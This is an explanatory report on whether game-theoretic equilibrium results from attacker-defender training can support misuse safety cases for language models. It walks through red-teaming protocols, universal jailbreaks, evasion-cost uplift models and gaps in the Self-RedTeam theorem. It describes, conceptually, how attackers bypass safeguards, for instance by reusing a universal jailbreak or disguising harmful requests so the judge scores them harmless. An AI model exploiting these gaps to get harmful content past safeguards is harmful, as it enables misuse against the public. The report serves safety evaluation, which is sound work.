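# Game-theoretic robustness results as evidence in misuse safety cases

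## Safety cases, jailbreaks and two-player games: the terms needed

Attacker-defender training is a way to make a language model harder to misuse. One model, the attacker, writes prompts intended to draw harmful answers from another model, the defender, and a judge (usually a third model) scores each answer as safe or unsafe. The attacker and defender both learn from the scores, so the defender trains on the weaknesses the attacker finds. Game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best move depends on what the other does, describes the point at which such a contest would settle, called an equilibrium. Several groups that train models this way have proved that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely, as scored by the judge.

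OpenAI has already used the method at scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe how the company trained an attacker against a varied population of defenders, with as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs, and then used that attacker to harden GPT-5.6. They focused mainly on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. They write that robustness "remains far from solved".

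Suppose a developer about to release a capable model tells an outside reviewer that it trained the model to equilibrium against an attacker, and that at equilibrium no prompt gets a harmful answer. The reviewer has to decide how strongly this claim supports the safety of the release. It might be nearly a proof that the release is safe, or it might be true only of an idealised model that nobody has built, facing an attacker unlike any real one.

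### Misuse, and the people who test for it

Misuse is a person deliberately using a model to cause harm, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls malicious use. Misuse excludes accidents and harm that a model causes without anyone asking. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses "safeguard" more narrowly in its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, to mean technical interventions by developers that stop users from eliciting harmful information or actions.

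*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with six safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, checks the identity of new users, runs classifiers over requests and answers, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of successful attacks, and updates its models every 24 hours against newly found attacks. Attacker-defender training is a version of the first safeguard, refusal training. Unless its guarantee is complete, a reviewer also needs to know how well the other five perform.

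A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a function that turns any question into an input that gets the answer an unrestricted model would have given. The function must be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out. Someone who needs fifty answers has to find only one universal jailbreak, but might otherwise have to find a new jailbreak for each question.

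A red team is a group of people whom a developer pays, or otherwise motivates, to show that they can get past the safeguards without doing any harm. They may be staff, contractors or outside users, and the attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained does the same work automatically. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a flaw, and a jailbreak bounty is the same offer for jailbreaks. In the red-teaming protocol in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper about classifiers that screen traffic to and from a model, participants receive eight harmful target queries, look for one strategy that works on all of them, and report how long it took. A response counts as a success if an automated grader gives it at least half the score of a response from a model without safeguards. A stricter or laxer threshold would give a different success rate for the same attacks.

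Resistance to jailbreaks is also separate from good behaviour on ordinary prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that two systems can score similarly on plain harmful requests but differ substantially in how easily an attacker can bypass their safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that robustness varies greatly between providers and domains, even though FAR.AI tested only weapons-related and cyber misuse, where developers have put in the most effort. A reviewer therefore cannot infer a system's robustness from a good score on ordinary safety tests or from the general state of the industry.

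### The parts of a safety case

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough to use under particular conditions. Nuclear operators, railways and aircraft makers have used safety cases for decades. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe the usual process, in which the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board or regulator. The starting presumption is that the system is unsafe.

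Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts:

- The **objective** fixes what "safe enough" means. One of their examples is a risk below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more.
- The **argument** breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and explains why the evidence supports them.
- The **evidence** consists of test results, mathematical models, expert judgements, records of procedures and, where they exist, formal proofs.
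- The **scope** states the conditions under which the case holds: which model, who has access, for how long, and on what assumptions.

An equilibrium theorem would enter a safety case as evidence. But Buhl and colleagues give a safeguard's resistance to jailbreaking as an example of an assumption that belongs under scope. A developer may therefore have either shown or assumed that a safeguard resists jailbreaking, and a reviewer should check which.

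They also insist that a safety case must be about outcomes. "We trained the model to equilibrium against an attacker" describes a process. The developer still has to argue from that process to a claim about how much harm the released model will enable, and this step looks the most open to challenge. Buhl and colleagues cite critics within safety engineering who think that safety cases give false assurance, and they concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners believe that it does.

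A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, breaks a step of the case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) recommends writing defeaters into the case so that readers can see how it might fail and what would repair it. In the reviewer's example, one defeater is that training stopped before the players reached equilibrium, and another is that the judge passed some harmful answers as safe.

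Goemans and colleagues also describe an argument step they call substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing that is easier to test. The developer in the example does this by replacing "malicious users cannot get harmful help" with "the attacker model cannot get harmful help". The step needs a side-claim that the attacker model is a fair stand-in for the users, which no theorem about the game can establish.

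### When robustness evidence matters

Some safety cases need no evidence about jailbreaks. Goemans and colleagues define an inability argument as one which holds that the system could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. For example, if a model knows too little chemistry to help a poisoner, jailbreaking it won't help either. A control argument holds that the system cannot do the harmful thing with its safeguards in place, so it depends on whether the safeguards withstand people trying to defeat them.

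The argument a developer can make depends on the model. In Clymer and colleagues' worked example, tests show that the model without safeguards gives meaningful help towards large-scale harm. That rules out an inability argument, so the developer has to estimate how far the safeguards reduce the risk. Buhl and colleagues expected in 2024 that early safety cases would rest on inability and that growing capabilities would eventually rule out that argument. By 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* was describing models as already highly capable in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons development and in offensive hacking. For the strongest current models in those domains, the reviewer is therefore likely to be reading a control argument, which makes the value of a robustness result a practical question.

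### A game with two prompts and two answers

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so one number per combination gives both payoffs. The table gives the defender's payoffs in a small game. The attacker chooses between two prompts, a harmful request in innocent wording and an innocent request that looks suspicious, and the defender either answers or refuses.

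| | Defender answers | Defender refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that looks innocent | −1 | +1 |
| Harmless request that looks harmful | +1 | 0 |

The numbers follow the scoring rules in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), assuming each rule is worth half a point. The defender gains half a point when its response is harmless and loses half when it is harmful. It gains another half for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses half for answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. Refusing a harmless request therefore scores zero, because the half point gained for a harmless response cancels the half point lost for refusing.

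Assume at first that the defender cannot tell the two requests apart. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. If the defender always answers, the attacker's best response is to send the harmful request, and the defender's best response to that is to refuse. But if the defender always refuses, the attacker's best response is to send the harmless request, and the defender's best response to that is to answer. The best responses therefore form a cycle, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

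A stable pair does exist if the players can randomise. If the defender answers a share *q* of prompts, its average payoff is 1 − 2*q* against the harmful request and *q* against the harmless one. The attacker will send whichever request gives the defender less, so the defender does best by making the two payoffs equal, at *q* = 1/3. The same calculation shows that the attacker should make one request in three harmful. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone, and such a pair of strategies is called a Nash equilibrium. The defender's average payoff there, 1/3, is called the value of the game. The defender can guarantee itself at least that much on average, and the attacker can prevent it from averaging more.

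At this equilibrium the defender still answers one harmful request in three. Its average score against the harmful request is positive, because two refusals at +1 outweigh one answer at −1. The defender is playing as well as it can under payoffs that weigh harm against needless refusal.

A fixed defender's exploitability is how much more than the value of the game a best-responding attacker gains against it. Four defenders in the small game have the following exploitabilities.

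| Share of prompts answered | Attacker's best response | Defender's payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harmless request | 0 | 1/3 |
| One third | Either | 1/3 | 0 |
| Half | Harmful request | 0 | 1/3 |
| All | Harmful request | −1 | 4/3 |

The defender that answers everything has the highest exploitability. The defender that refuses everything has the same exploitability as the one that answers half of all harmful requests, although the two pose very different weapons risks. Exploitability combines two failings, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and only the first enables misuse. A reviewer would therefore need to know the payoffs to interpret an exploitability figure.

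If the defender can recognise which requests are harmful, it can refuse those and answer the harmless ones. It then scores +1 whatever the attacker sends, so the value of the game rises from 1/3 to 1. Language models do see the prompt before they respond, so *MAGIC* (2026), another paper on attacker-defender training, treats the game as a sequence in which the defender moves after the attacker. Its solution concept is the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender responds optimally to every possible prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. A Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is a weaker requirement. It ensures that no prompt can push the defender's expected payoff below the value of the game, but the defender's response to an unsent prompt need not be the best one available.

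Self-play, which trains an attacker and a defender by having them play each other, is the same game with an enormous table. The rows are all the prompts the attacker could write, the columns are all the responses the defender could give, and each cell holds the judge's score, which Liu and colleagues place between −1 and 1. In their system, Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both roles. As attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless request to mislead the defender, and as defender, it responds to the rewritten version. Classifiers then decide whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. Reinforcement learning shifts the model towards whatever scored well in each role. The table is too large to write out, so it can't be solved the way the small one can, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard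 to reach in practice. Other training games fit the table less well. Wallace and colleagues describe their rewards as typically asymmetric, since the attacker is rewarded for a successful attack and the defender for completing the original task. Each cell then needs two numbers, which need not sum to zero, so a theorem about zero-sum games does not automatically apply.

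## How a misuse safety case turns safeguard tests into a risk estimate

A safety case requires an estimate of harm, but a training game produces only a score. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues, three of whom work at UK AISI, published an example of how a developer could get from safeguard tests to such an estimate. They built on a five-step process from AISI's February 2025 post *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which people they must stop, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans to repeat the tests as new jailbreaks appear, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The process doesn't specify how much effort an attacker should have to spend before a release counts as safe enough. The example safety case gives one answer, which AISI introduced in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*,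 a post that describes it as "not the only pathway".

### Testing the safeguards

The case concerns novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice makes a misuse attempt by spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Threat experts narrow a broad category, such as offensive hacking, to one route, such as writing a virus, and then write the harmful requests that a novice on that route would need answered. The requests should cover every stage of the route in the proportions a malicious person would use. If the real requests are too dangerous to hand out, the developer can substitute safer ones, but it has to justify the substitution, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards just as thoroughly on both kinds. The team that builds the safeguards never sees the test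 requests, so it can't tune the safeguards to them.

A red team then tries to get the requests answered. Some members are contractors who earn a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, and others are entrants in a public competition who earn money only for answered requests. Members should hold no shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer that the model pass. They may send any input, take the requests in any order, search the internet, and use a cash budget to buy jailbreaks on black markets. A grader scores each submission from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model without safeguards, and a member can keep resubmitting until the score is high enough. Several of these rules deliberately favour the attacker. A real novice needs the answers in a particular order and has no grader to confirm that an answer is right, so should be slower than the red team.

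Each member's work produces an evasion cost curve, which plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards. The rest of the calculation depends on evasion cost, the time an attacker must spend to get a given number of harmful requests answered.

The developer tests account bans separately. It tells a red-team member when a ban would have happened and adds a time penalty to that member's curve. Actual bans would make the results noisy, because members would spend their time opening new accounts. To set the penalty, a second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the red team can't use.

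A red-team member with a universal jailbreak could work through the whole set of requests before the developer's next daily update, but a real novice could use only a few answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore patches after every third answered request as well as daily. It then combines the curves and extrapolates to a distribution of evasion times for any number of requests.

### The uplift model

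An uplift model turns evasion cost into the added risk of harm from deploying a model. Clymer and colleagues' version has seven inputs:

- *a*, the expected number of misuse attempts a year
- *D*, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- *f*(*t*), the distribution of the time *t* that novices are willing to spend on an attempt
- *N*(*t*), the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds with no assistant
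- *B*(*t*), the same chance with the assistant but without safeguards
- *Q*, the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day to the assistant without safeguards
- *E*(*r*), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests

The red team supplies only *E*(*r*). Threat experts estimate the other six, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities for *B*(*t*) and *Q*. If *S*(*t*) is the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant, the model consists of four equations:

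Uplift = risk with the safeguarded assistant − risk with no assistant

Risk with no assistant = *a* × *D* × ∫ *N*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Risk with the safeguarded assistant = *a* × *D* × ∫ *S*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*S*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *B*(*r*/*Q*)

The integrals average the chance of success over how long novices spend. The last equation represents safeguards only as a delay. A novice who would make *r* requests in *r*/*Q* days without safeguards needs *E*(*r*) more days with them to get the same answers and reach the same chance of success.

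Clymer and colleagues print the second equation with *B*(*t*), the curve for the assistant without safeguards, instead of the *N*(*t*) used above. This looks like a slip, because the equation describes a world with no assistant, and their definitions call for *N*(*t*) there. The printed version would make the uplift zero or negative for every model, because an attacker slowed by safeguards never does better than one who faces none.

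The safety case lists six assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". It assumes that a novice needs at least two weeks to succeed, that the number of attempts a year is fixed, and that each attempt is independent of the others. It also assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. The last two assumptions are that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that they gain nothing from exceeding a fixed number of requests per day. The fixed number of attempts looks especially doubtful, since a model that makes an attack easier might also tempt more people to try.

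### A worked example

Suppose ten novices a year each spend 60 days on an attempt, and each would make ten requests a day. With an assistant that has no safeguards, an attempt's chance of success is its length in days divided by 600, or 10% for 60 days. Without an assistant, it is 4%. These numbers are invented, and the table leaves out *D*, so it shows successful attempts instead of damage.

| Situation | Requests answered in 60 days | Chance of success | Successes a year | Uplift |
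|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | None | 4% | 0.40 | None |
| Assistant without safeguards | 600 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Evasion costs 0.1 day per request | 300 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Universal jailbreak costs 5 days once | 550 | 9.2% | 0.92 | 0.52 |

In the third row, each request takes 0.1 day to make and requires another 0.1 day of evasion. The novice therefore spends half of the 60 days on evasion and gets 30 days' worth of help, which lowers the chance of success to 30/600. In the last row, the novice spends five days finding a universal jailbreak, then uses the model for the remaining 55 days as if it had no safeguards. The equation as printed would have put the risk with no assistant at 1.00 and the uplift in the third row at −0.50, which would mean that releasing the model prevented harm.

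A reviewer can also work backwards from the developer's threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 extra successes a year, the chance of success must not exceed 6%, which corresponds to an attacker spending 24 days on evasion and 36 on useful work. Over 360 requests, that is about 32 minutes of evasion per request in an eight-hour working day. A universal jailbreak would have to take at least 24 days to find.

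The time needed to evade safeguards varies between attackers, and the average hides those who account for most of the risk. Suppose three in four novices spend 0.1 day per request and the rest find the five-day universal jailbreak. The average chance of success is about 6%, and the uplift is just above the threshold of 0.2, even though most attackers make little progress. A developer that put the typical red-team member's curve into the model would miss that the uplift exceeds the threshold.

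If the developer spots each universal jailbreak and blocks it within a day, the novice gets one day of help for every five days of searching. Over 60 days, the novice gets 100 answers and has a 1.7% chance of success, so they would do better without the assistant. The risk from a jailbreak that takes five days to find therefore depends heavily on how quickly the developer notices it, which refusal training doesn't affect.

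### What the developer does after release

Clymer and colleagues add three policies because attackers keep finding new methods after a model is released. The developer deploys the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the safeguard tests running throughout deployment, for instance as a bug bounty, and gives the red team months to search. If a test predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

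To check that a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. In the simulation, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month limit is enough. They assume that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts, although a widely shared jailbreak plausibly would.

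The three months also depend on the inputs. In the worked example above, with evasion at 0.1 day per request, an attempt that ends 12 days after the collapse has had 48 days at half speed and 12 at full speed. That makes 36 useful days and a 6% chance of success, which puts the annual rate at the threshold of 0.2. A developer that took a month to respond would be too late. A reviewer therefore needs to see the simulation run with the developer's own inputs.

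### The claim tree, and where a game-theoretic result would go

Clymer and colleagues arrange all of this as a tree, in which the lower claims support the higher ones.

| Claim | What the developer asserts | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant doesn't raise risk above the threshold | C1, C2 and C3 |
| C1 | The assistant could do so only by helping novices along the chosen route | Expert reading of capability tests |
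| C2 | Safeguards and policies keep risk along that route below the threshold | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 |
| C2.1 | The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month | The three policies |
| C2.2 | The tests cautiously bound risk one month ahead | C2.2.1 to C2.2.4 |
| C2.2.1 | The main evaluation lower-bounds the effectiveness of the safeguards | Red-team set-up and expert assessment |
| C2.2.2 | The estimated time cost of bans is cautious | Separate test of bans |
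| C2.2.3 | The uplift model is cautious about current risk | Expert assessment |
| C2.2.4 | The model bounds the risk if safeguards suddenly fail | Expert assessment |
| C2.3 | The estimated risk one month ahead is below the threshold | Output of the uplift model |
| C3 | The safeguards stay in place | The developer's commitments |

Much of the safety case relies on expert judgement. C1 depends on it entirely and is already hard to defend in some domains. *AI Security Leaderboard* cites reports that terrorist groups have used models in combat operations and that states have used them for cyberattacks, and neither the terrorist groups nor the states are novices.

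A game-theoretic result belongs under claim C2.2.1, that the evaluation doesn't overstate how strong the safeguards are, because an equilibrium theorem concerns how well one safeguard resists the strongest possible attacker. Clymer and colleagues support C2.2.1 with four claims: the harmful requests are representative of what misusers would ask; the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in deployment; red-team members are more skilled than novices, equally well resourced, and properly motivated; and the model behaves in the test as it does in deployment.

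If a theorem covered every prompt and applied to the released model, the safety case would not need the claim about red-team skill, because no attacker, however skilled, could beat the bound. The choice of requests would also matter less if the judge in the game scored every kind of harmful answer correctly. The developer would still have to show that the released model matches the defender in the theorem, which is a version of the claim about test and deployment safeguards. The theorem would provide no evidence for the branches on novices, bans, response times or the uplift model.

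A more modest option is to use a trained attacker as an extra member of the red team and plot its evasion cost curve. AISI lists automated robustness tests that use AI among the kinds of evidence a developer can gather. The developer would have to freeze the defender and train a fresh attacker against it, or bring in attackers from outside. This is because part of Clymer and colleagues' evidence that a red team is competent is that the developer doesn't train against its queries, except through routine patching, so that the safeguards don't overfit to its strategies. An attacker trained alongside the defender doesn't meet this condition, because the defender has learned from its prompts.

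### From success per try to evasion cost

The uplift model's input is evasion effort, measured in days, but a training game produces payoffs. A developer who knows the scoring rules can use these payoffs to work out the chance that an attempt gets a harmful answer. An exploitability figure alone isn't enough to work out that chance, as the two-prompt game in the previous section showed.

Suppose each try takes time *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. An attacker then needs 1/*p* tries on average, so each answered request takes an average of *c*/*p*. If a try takes 0.01 day (just under five minutes of an eight-hour day) and *p* is 10%, each answered request takes 0.1 day, the figure in the third row of the worked example. If *p* is 1%, each answered request takes a full day. The novice then gets about 55 answers in 60 days and has a 0.9% chance of success, well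 below the 4% chance with no assistant.

All of this holds only if every request needs a new search. If the 1% is instead the chance that a random jailbreak method is universal, the novice spends one day finding such a method, reuses it for the remaining 59 days, and has a 9.8% chance of success. The same 1% can therefore imply either negligible risk or almost the full risk of an unprotected model. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge scores as successful, doesn't distinguish the two cases unless the tester also records whether the successful prompts work on other requests.

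A record with no successes leaves the same ambiguity. If 1,000 independent tries all fail, a standard statistical rule puts the chance of success per try below about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At 0.01 day per try, the expected search time is then at least 3.3 days. A novice who needed 3.3 days for every request would fail, but one who needed them only once, to find a universal jailbreak, would still have a 9.4% chance of success.

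In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding one universal jailbreak, the reusable case, as the price per attempt, times the number of candidate methods tried before one works, times the number of attempts spent on each candidate. It assumes the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on about a hundred requests. A candidate counts as universal if it works on at least three-quarters of the requests in a domain. FAR.AI also corrects for near-duplicates, since ten variants of one idea are harder to find than ten different ideas. The simple *c*/*p* formula doesn't account for this because it treats tries as independent.

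For chemical weapons requests, the estimated cost of evading the safeguards was $102 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $307 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a less efficient attacker, who skipped the eight-request screen and tested every candidate in full, the estimates were $719 and about $3,300, seven to eleven times as high for the same safeguards. An evasion cost therefore always depends on the kind of attacker assumed, and C2.2.1 requires the developer to assume a capable one.

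FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports, with 95% confidence, that finding one by its method would cost at least $14,200, if one exists. That is less than half of the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues assume for a novice, so the bound alone doesn't show that a novice couldn't afford to find one. The dollar figures cover fees for using the model and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. For attackers without those tools, FAR.AI treats the figures as a relative comparison. A developer would also have to convert them into days for the uplift model. AISI's measure, the expert time required to find a jailbreak, is closer to what the uplift model needs. For biological misuse, that time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

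Errors by the judge that scores the tests carry over into the risk estimate. When FAR.AI validated its automated judge on 600 responses, the judge missed 23.6% of those that human reviewers counted as successful jailbreaks. If a developer's judge missed the same share, the true chance of success would be about 1.3 times the measured one, and the true cost per request would be about a quarter lower than measured.

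### Uncertain inputs, harms that need few answers, and later guidance

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but warn against relying on a safety case that is highly sensitive to the model's details. The worked example has this sensitivity, since it crossed the threshold when one novice in four found a universal jailbreak. Cautious inputs are a partial remedy, but Clymer and colleagues note that excessive caution risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit.

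Clymer and colleagues also say that the method is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests. In the worked example, where each answer takes 0.1 day, safeguards delay an attacker who needs 300 answers by 30 days, but one who needs five by only half a day. For five answers to take 60 days at 0.01 day per try, each try's chance of success would have to be below one in 1,200, and finding a universal jailbreak would have to take at least 60 days. A proof that the defender answers every prompt safely would help most with these harms, but a small gap between the theorem and the released model would also do the most damage here. Harms that unfold quickly are a further problem because a developer can't patch or restrict access in time, and the paper leaves them as an open question.

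AISI mentions that a developer could also support a release with inability arguments or with societal resilience, such as hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In the uplift model, resilience would lower the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does, but would not change the effort needed to evade safeguards.

The method doesn't appear to have changed since 2025. UK AISI invited feedback on its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* and said it expected to update them, but its list of safeguard and red-team posts, as of 23 November 2026, includes no revised version of the principles or the example safety case. The most recent post on the list is a case study of how the choice of attack strategy can make tests of monitors misleading. The same problem could affect C2.2.1, since a red team that picks weak attacks makes safeguards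 look stronger than they are. In October 2026, AISI set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry to develop them, so further guidance may follow.

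## What the equilibrium theorems for attacker-defender training prove

No published equilibrium theorem covers every prompt and every answer, although a developer citing one under claim C2.2.1 would like it to. A reviewer can find most of the gaps with a little algebra.

### Self-RedTeam's theorem and its proof

Liu and colleagues state their Theorem 1 for a simplified version of the Self-RedTeam game. The judge, which they call a reward model, scores an unsafe response −1 and a safe one zero or more. According to the theorem, if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to any prompt scores at least zero and is therefore safe. They assume that a refusal scores zero because it is safe but unhelpful, which they consider consistent with most reward models in safety training.

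They prove the theorem by contradiction. Suppose the players are at an equilibrium, yet the defender's response to some prompt is unsafe.

1. An attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would then average −1.
2. At an equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so its present strategy must already hold the defender to −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would average zero or more against this same attacker.
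4. The defender could therefore gain by switching to refusal, so the players were not at an equilibrium after all.

The proof is correct for the game as described. The defender can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by refusing everything, so its payoff in any equilibrium must be at least that high. The argument doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is or how it words its prompts, which makes the result attractive for a safety case.

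In an appendix, Liu and colleagues describe the theorem as a statement about what an equilibrium is like, "not a guarantee of convergence to one". They offer some evidence that training moves toward an equilibrium, because the share of exchanges in which the defender's response is harmless settles near 100%. But in their control experiment, a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks, with no opponent adapting to it, also reached near-perfect harmlessness, and faster. They attribute this to overfitting. The control weakens their evidence because it shows that a defender can have a high win rate against its training attacks and be nowhere near an equilibrium.

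Self-RedTeam also uses one network for both roles, which fits awkwardly with the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing alone, but here any change to one player's weights also changes the other player. When Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model this way, its tendency to refuse carried over to the attacker role. The attacker refused to write roughly a quarter of its attacks (1,144 of 4,527), so it was hardly playing a best response. The refusal rate for Qwen models was about 0.1% or lower.

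### Sampled answers, and prompts the attacker never sends

The proof treats the defender's response to a prompt as one fixed text with one score. Language models usually sample their responses, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. For sampled responses, the proof bounds only the average score.

Let *V* be the value of the game, *s* the mean score of the defender's safe responses to some prompt, and *p* the probability that its response to that prompt is unsafe. At an equilibrium no prompt can push the defender's average below *V*, so

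(1 − *p*) × *s* − *p* ≥ *V*, which gives *p* ≤ (*s* − *V*) / (1 + *s*).

On a prompt that the attacker sends, *p* has to be zero, because otherwise the defender could raise its average by swapping each unsafe response for a refusal. The defender has no such incentive on prompts that the attacker never sends, so *p* can be as high as the limit there, which is 20% when *s* = 1 and *V* = 0.6.

A game with two prompts shows how this can happen. The best possible response to prompt A scores 0.6, perhaps because the question is hard to answer both safely and well. The best response to prompt B scores 1, and an unsafe response to it scores −1. The attacker always sends A and the defender always gives its best response, so the value of the game is 0.6. If the attacker sent B, the defender would give the best response 80% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, for an average of 0.8 − 0.2 =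 0.6. This is a Nash equilibrium despite the unsafe responses to B, because the attacker gains nothing by switching to B and the defender gains nothing by improving its response to a prompt the attacker never sends.

A real attacker has no reason to keep to A. Someone who sent B ten times would have about an 89% chance of getting at least one unsafe response. Suppose every request the novice needs in the uplift model's worked example were like B. The equilibrium permits this because its limit applies to each unsent prompt separately. At 0.01 day per try, evasion would add an average of 0.05 day to each answer. The novice would get 400 answers in 60 days and have a 6.7% chance of success, which means about 0.27 extra successes a year, above the example's threshold of 0.2.

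The size of the gap depends on *V*. The published proof shows only that *V* is at least zero, and with *V* = 0 and *s* = 1 the limit on unsafe responses is 50%. But if every prompt has a response that gets the maximum score and the defender can find it, *V* equals the maximum and the limit falls to zero. The limit is also zero on any prompt where the only safe response is a refusal that scores zero. The attacker could send that prompt, so *V* is exactly zero, and any unsafe response would bring the average score below that. A reviewer would want to know how the scoring works before deciding which case applies.

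### The rewards in the actual training game

Liu and colleagues train on a reward with two parts, and in their appendix they equate this reward with the score in the theorem. The rules are the same as in the small game at the start. The defender gains or loses *h* for harmlessness and *f* for refusing or answering correctly. Three yes-or-no judgements give eight cases, and the last column sets both *h* and *f* to one half, as in the small game.

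| Prompt judged | Response judged | Refusal? | Defender's score | Score if *h* = *f* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | Yes | *h* + *f* | +1 |
| Harmful | Harmless | No | *h* − *f* | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | No | −*h* − *f* | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | Yes | −*h* + *f* | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless | No | *h* + *f* | +1 |
| Harmless | Harmless | Yes | *h* − *f* | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | No | −*h* + *f* | 0 |
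| Harmless | Harmful | Yes | −*h* − *f* | −1 |

Two of the harmful outcomes score zero when the amounts are equal. One is a response that the judge counts as both a refusal and harmful, such as a text that declines and then supplies the content. The other, which matters more for misuse, is a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge considers harmless. The theorem treats every score of zero or more as safe, so under these rewards a defender could satisfy it while giving harmful answers to such prompts. If unsafe responses to a prompt score zero instead of −1, the limit on sampled answers also loosens to (*s* − *V*) / *s*, which is 40% for the earlier figures and 100% if *V* is zero.

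If *h* is larger than *f*, the proof is easy to repair. Every harmful response scores below zero and every harmless one scores above zero, so the proof goes through with "below zero" in place of "−1". This repair fails if *f* is larger. With *h* = ¼ and *f* = ¾, a harmful answer to a harmless-looking prompt scores +½. Refusing a harmless prompt scores −½, so a defender that refuses everything is no longer guaranteed a score of at least zero. A reviewer should therefore ask the developer for *h* and *f*.

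The attacker in training also has little incentive to seek this case, although a misuser would. When *h* and *f* are equal, an attacker earns nothing for getting a harmful answer to a harmless-looking prompt. If the prompt came from a harmful seed, it also loses a further reward, because Liu and colleagues reward the attacker for rewrites that the judge puts in the same category as the original. Training therefore steers the attacker away from disguising a harmful request so well that the judge no longer recognises it. How often a judge makes that mistake is a separate question, but a guarantee "as judged by the reward model" already includes the judge's mistakes.

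### A constraint that forbids the refuser

Liu and colleagues also train on reward terms for using the right output format and keeping the intent of the seed prompt. These terms are not zero-sum, so to keep the theorem, the appendix treats them as limits on which strategies the players may use. The attacker must follow the format and remain able to produce benign prompts. The defender must follow its format and "must not refuse benign queries". They conclude that the theorem applies "verbatim" to this constrained game.

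The published proof doesn't work unchanged under the new rule. Step 3 compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the rule bans. Step 1 is also in doubt, since an attacker that sends the same harmful prompt every time seems unable to produce benign ones. The rule may mean that half of the attacker's prompts must be benign, in line with the even mix of seeds in training. In that case, an attacker that knows a prompt with an unsafe response can push the defender's score down only to the average of −1 and its score on benign prompts. If the defender scores +1 on those, the average is zero, and the proof no longer reaches a contradiction.

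A different proof works, at least in theory. It replaces the refuser with a defender that refuses every prompt the judge calls harmful and gives some harmless, helpful reply to every prompt the judge calls benign. This defender obeys the rule and earns the top score, *h* + *f*, on every prompt, so the value of the game is *h* + *f*. If an allowed attacker could send a prompt that got a worse response, it would pull the average score below that value, so no such prompt exists at an equilibrium. This conclusion is stronger than the original because it covers each sampled answer, not only the average.

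However, this argument assumes that such a defender is among the available strategies. That is a reasonable assumption if the defender can choose its response to each prompt separately, since nearly any benign question has at least one harmless reply. For an actual neural network, the assumption is that some setting of the weights classifies every possible prompt correctly, which is close to what the developer set out to show.

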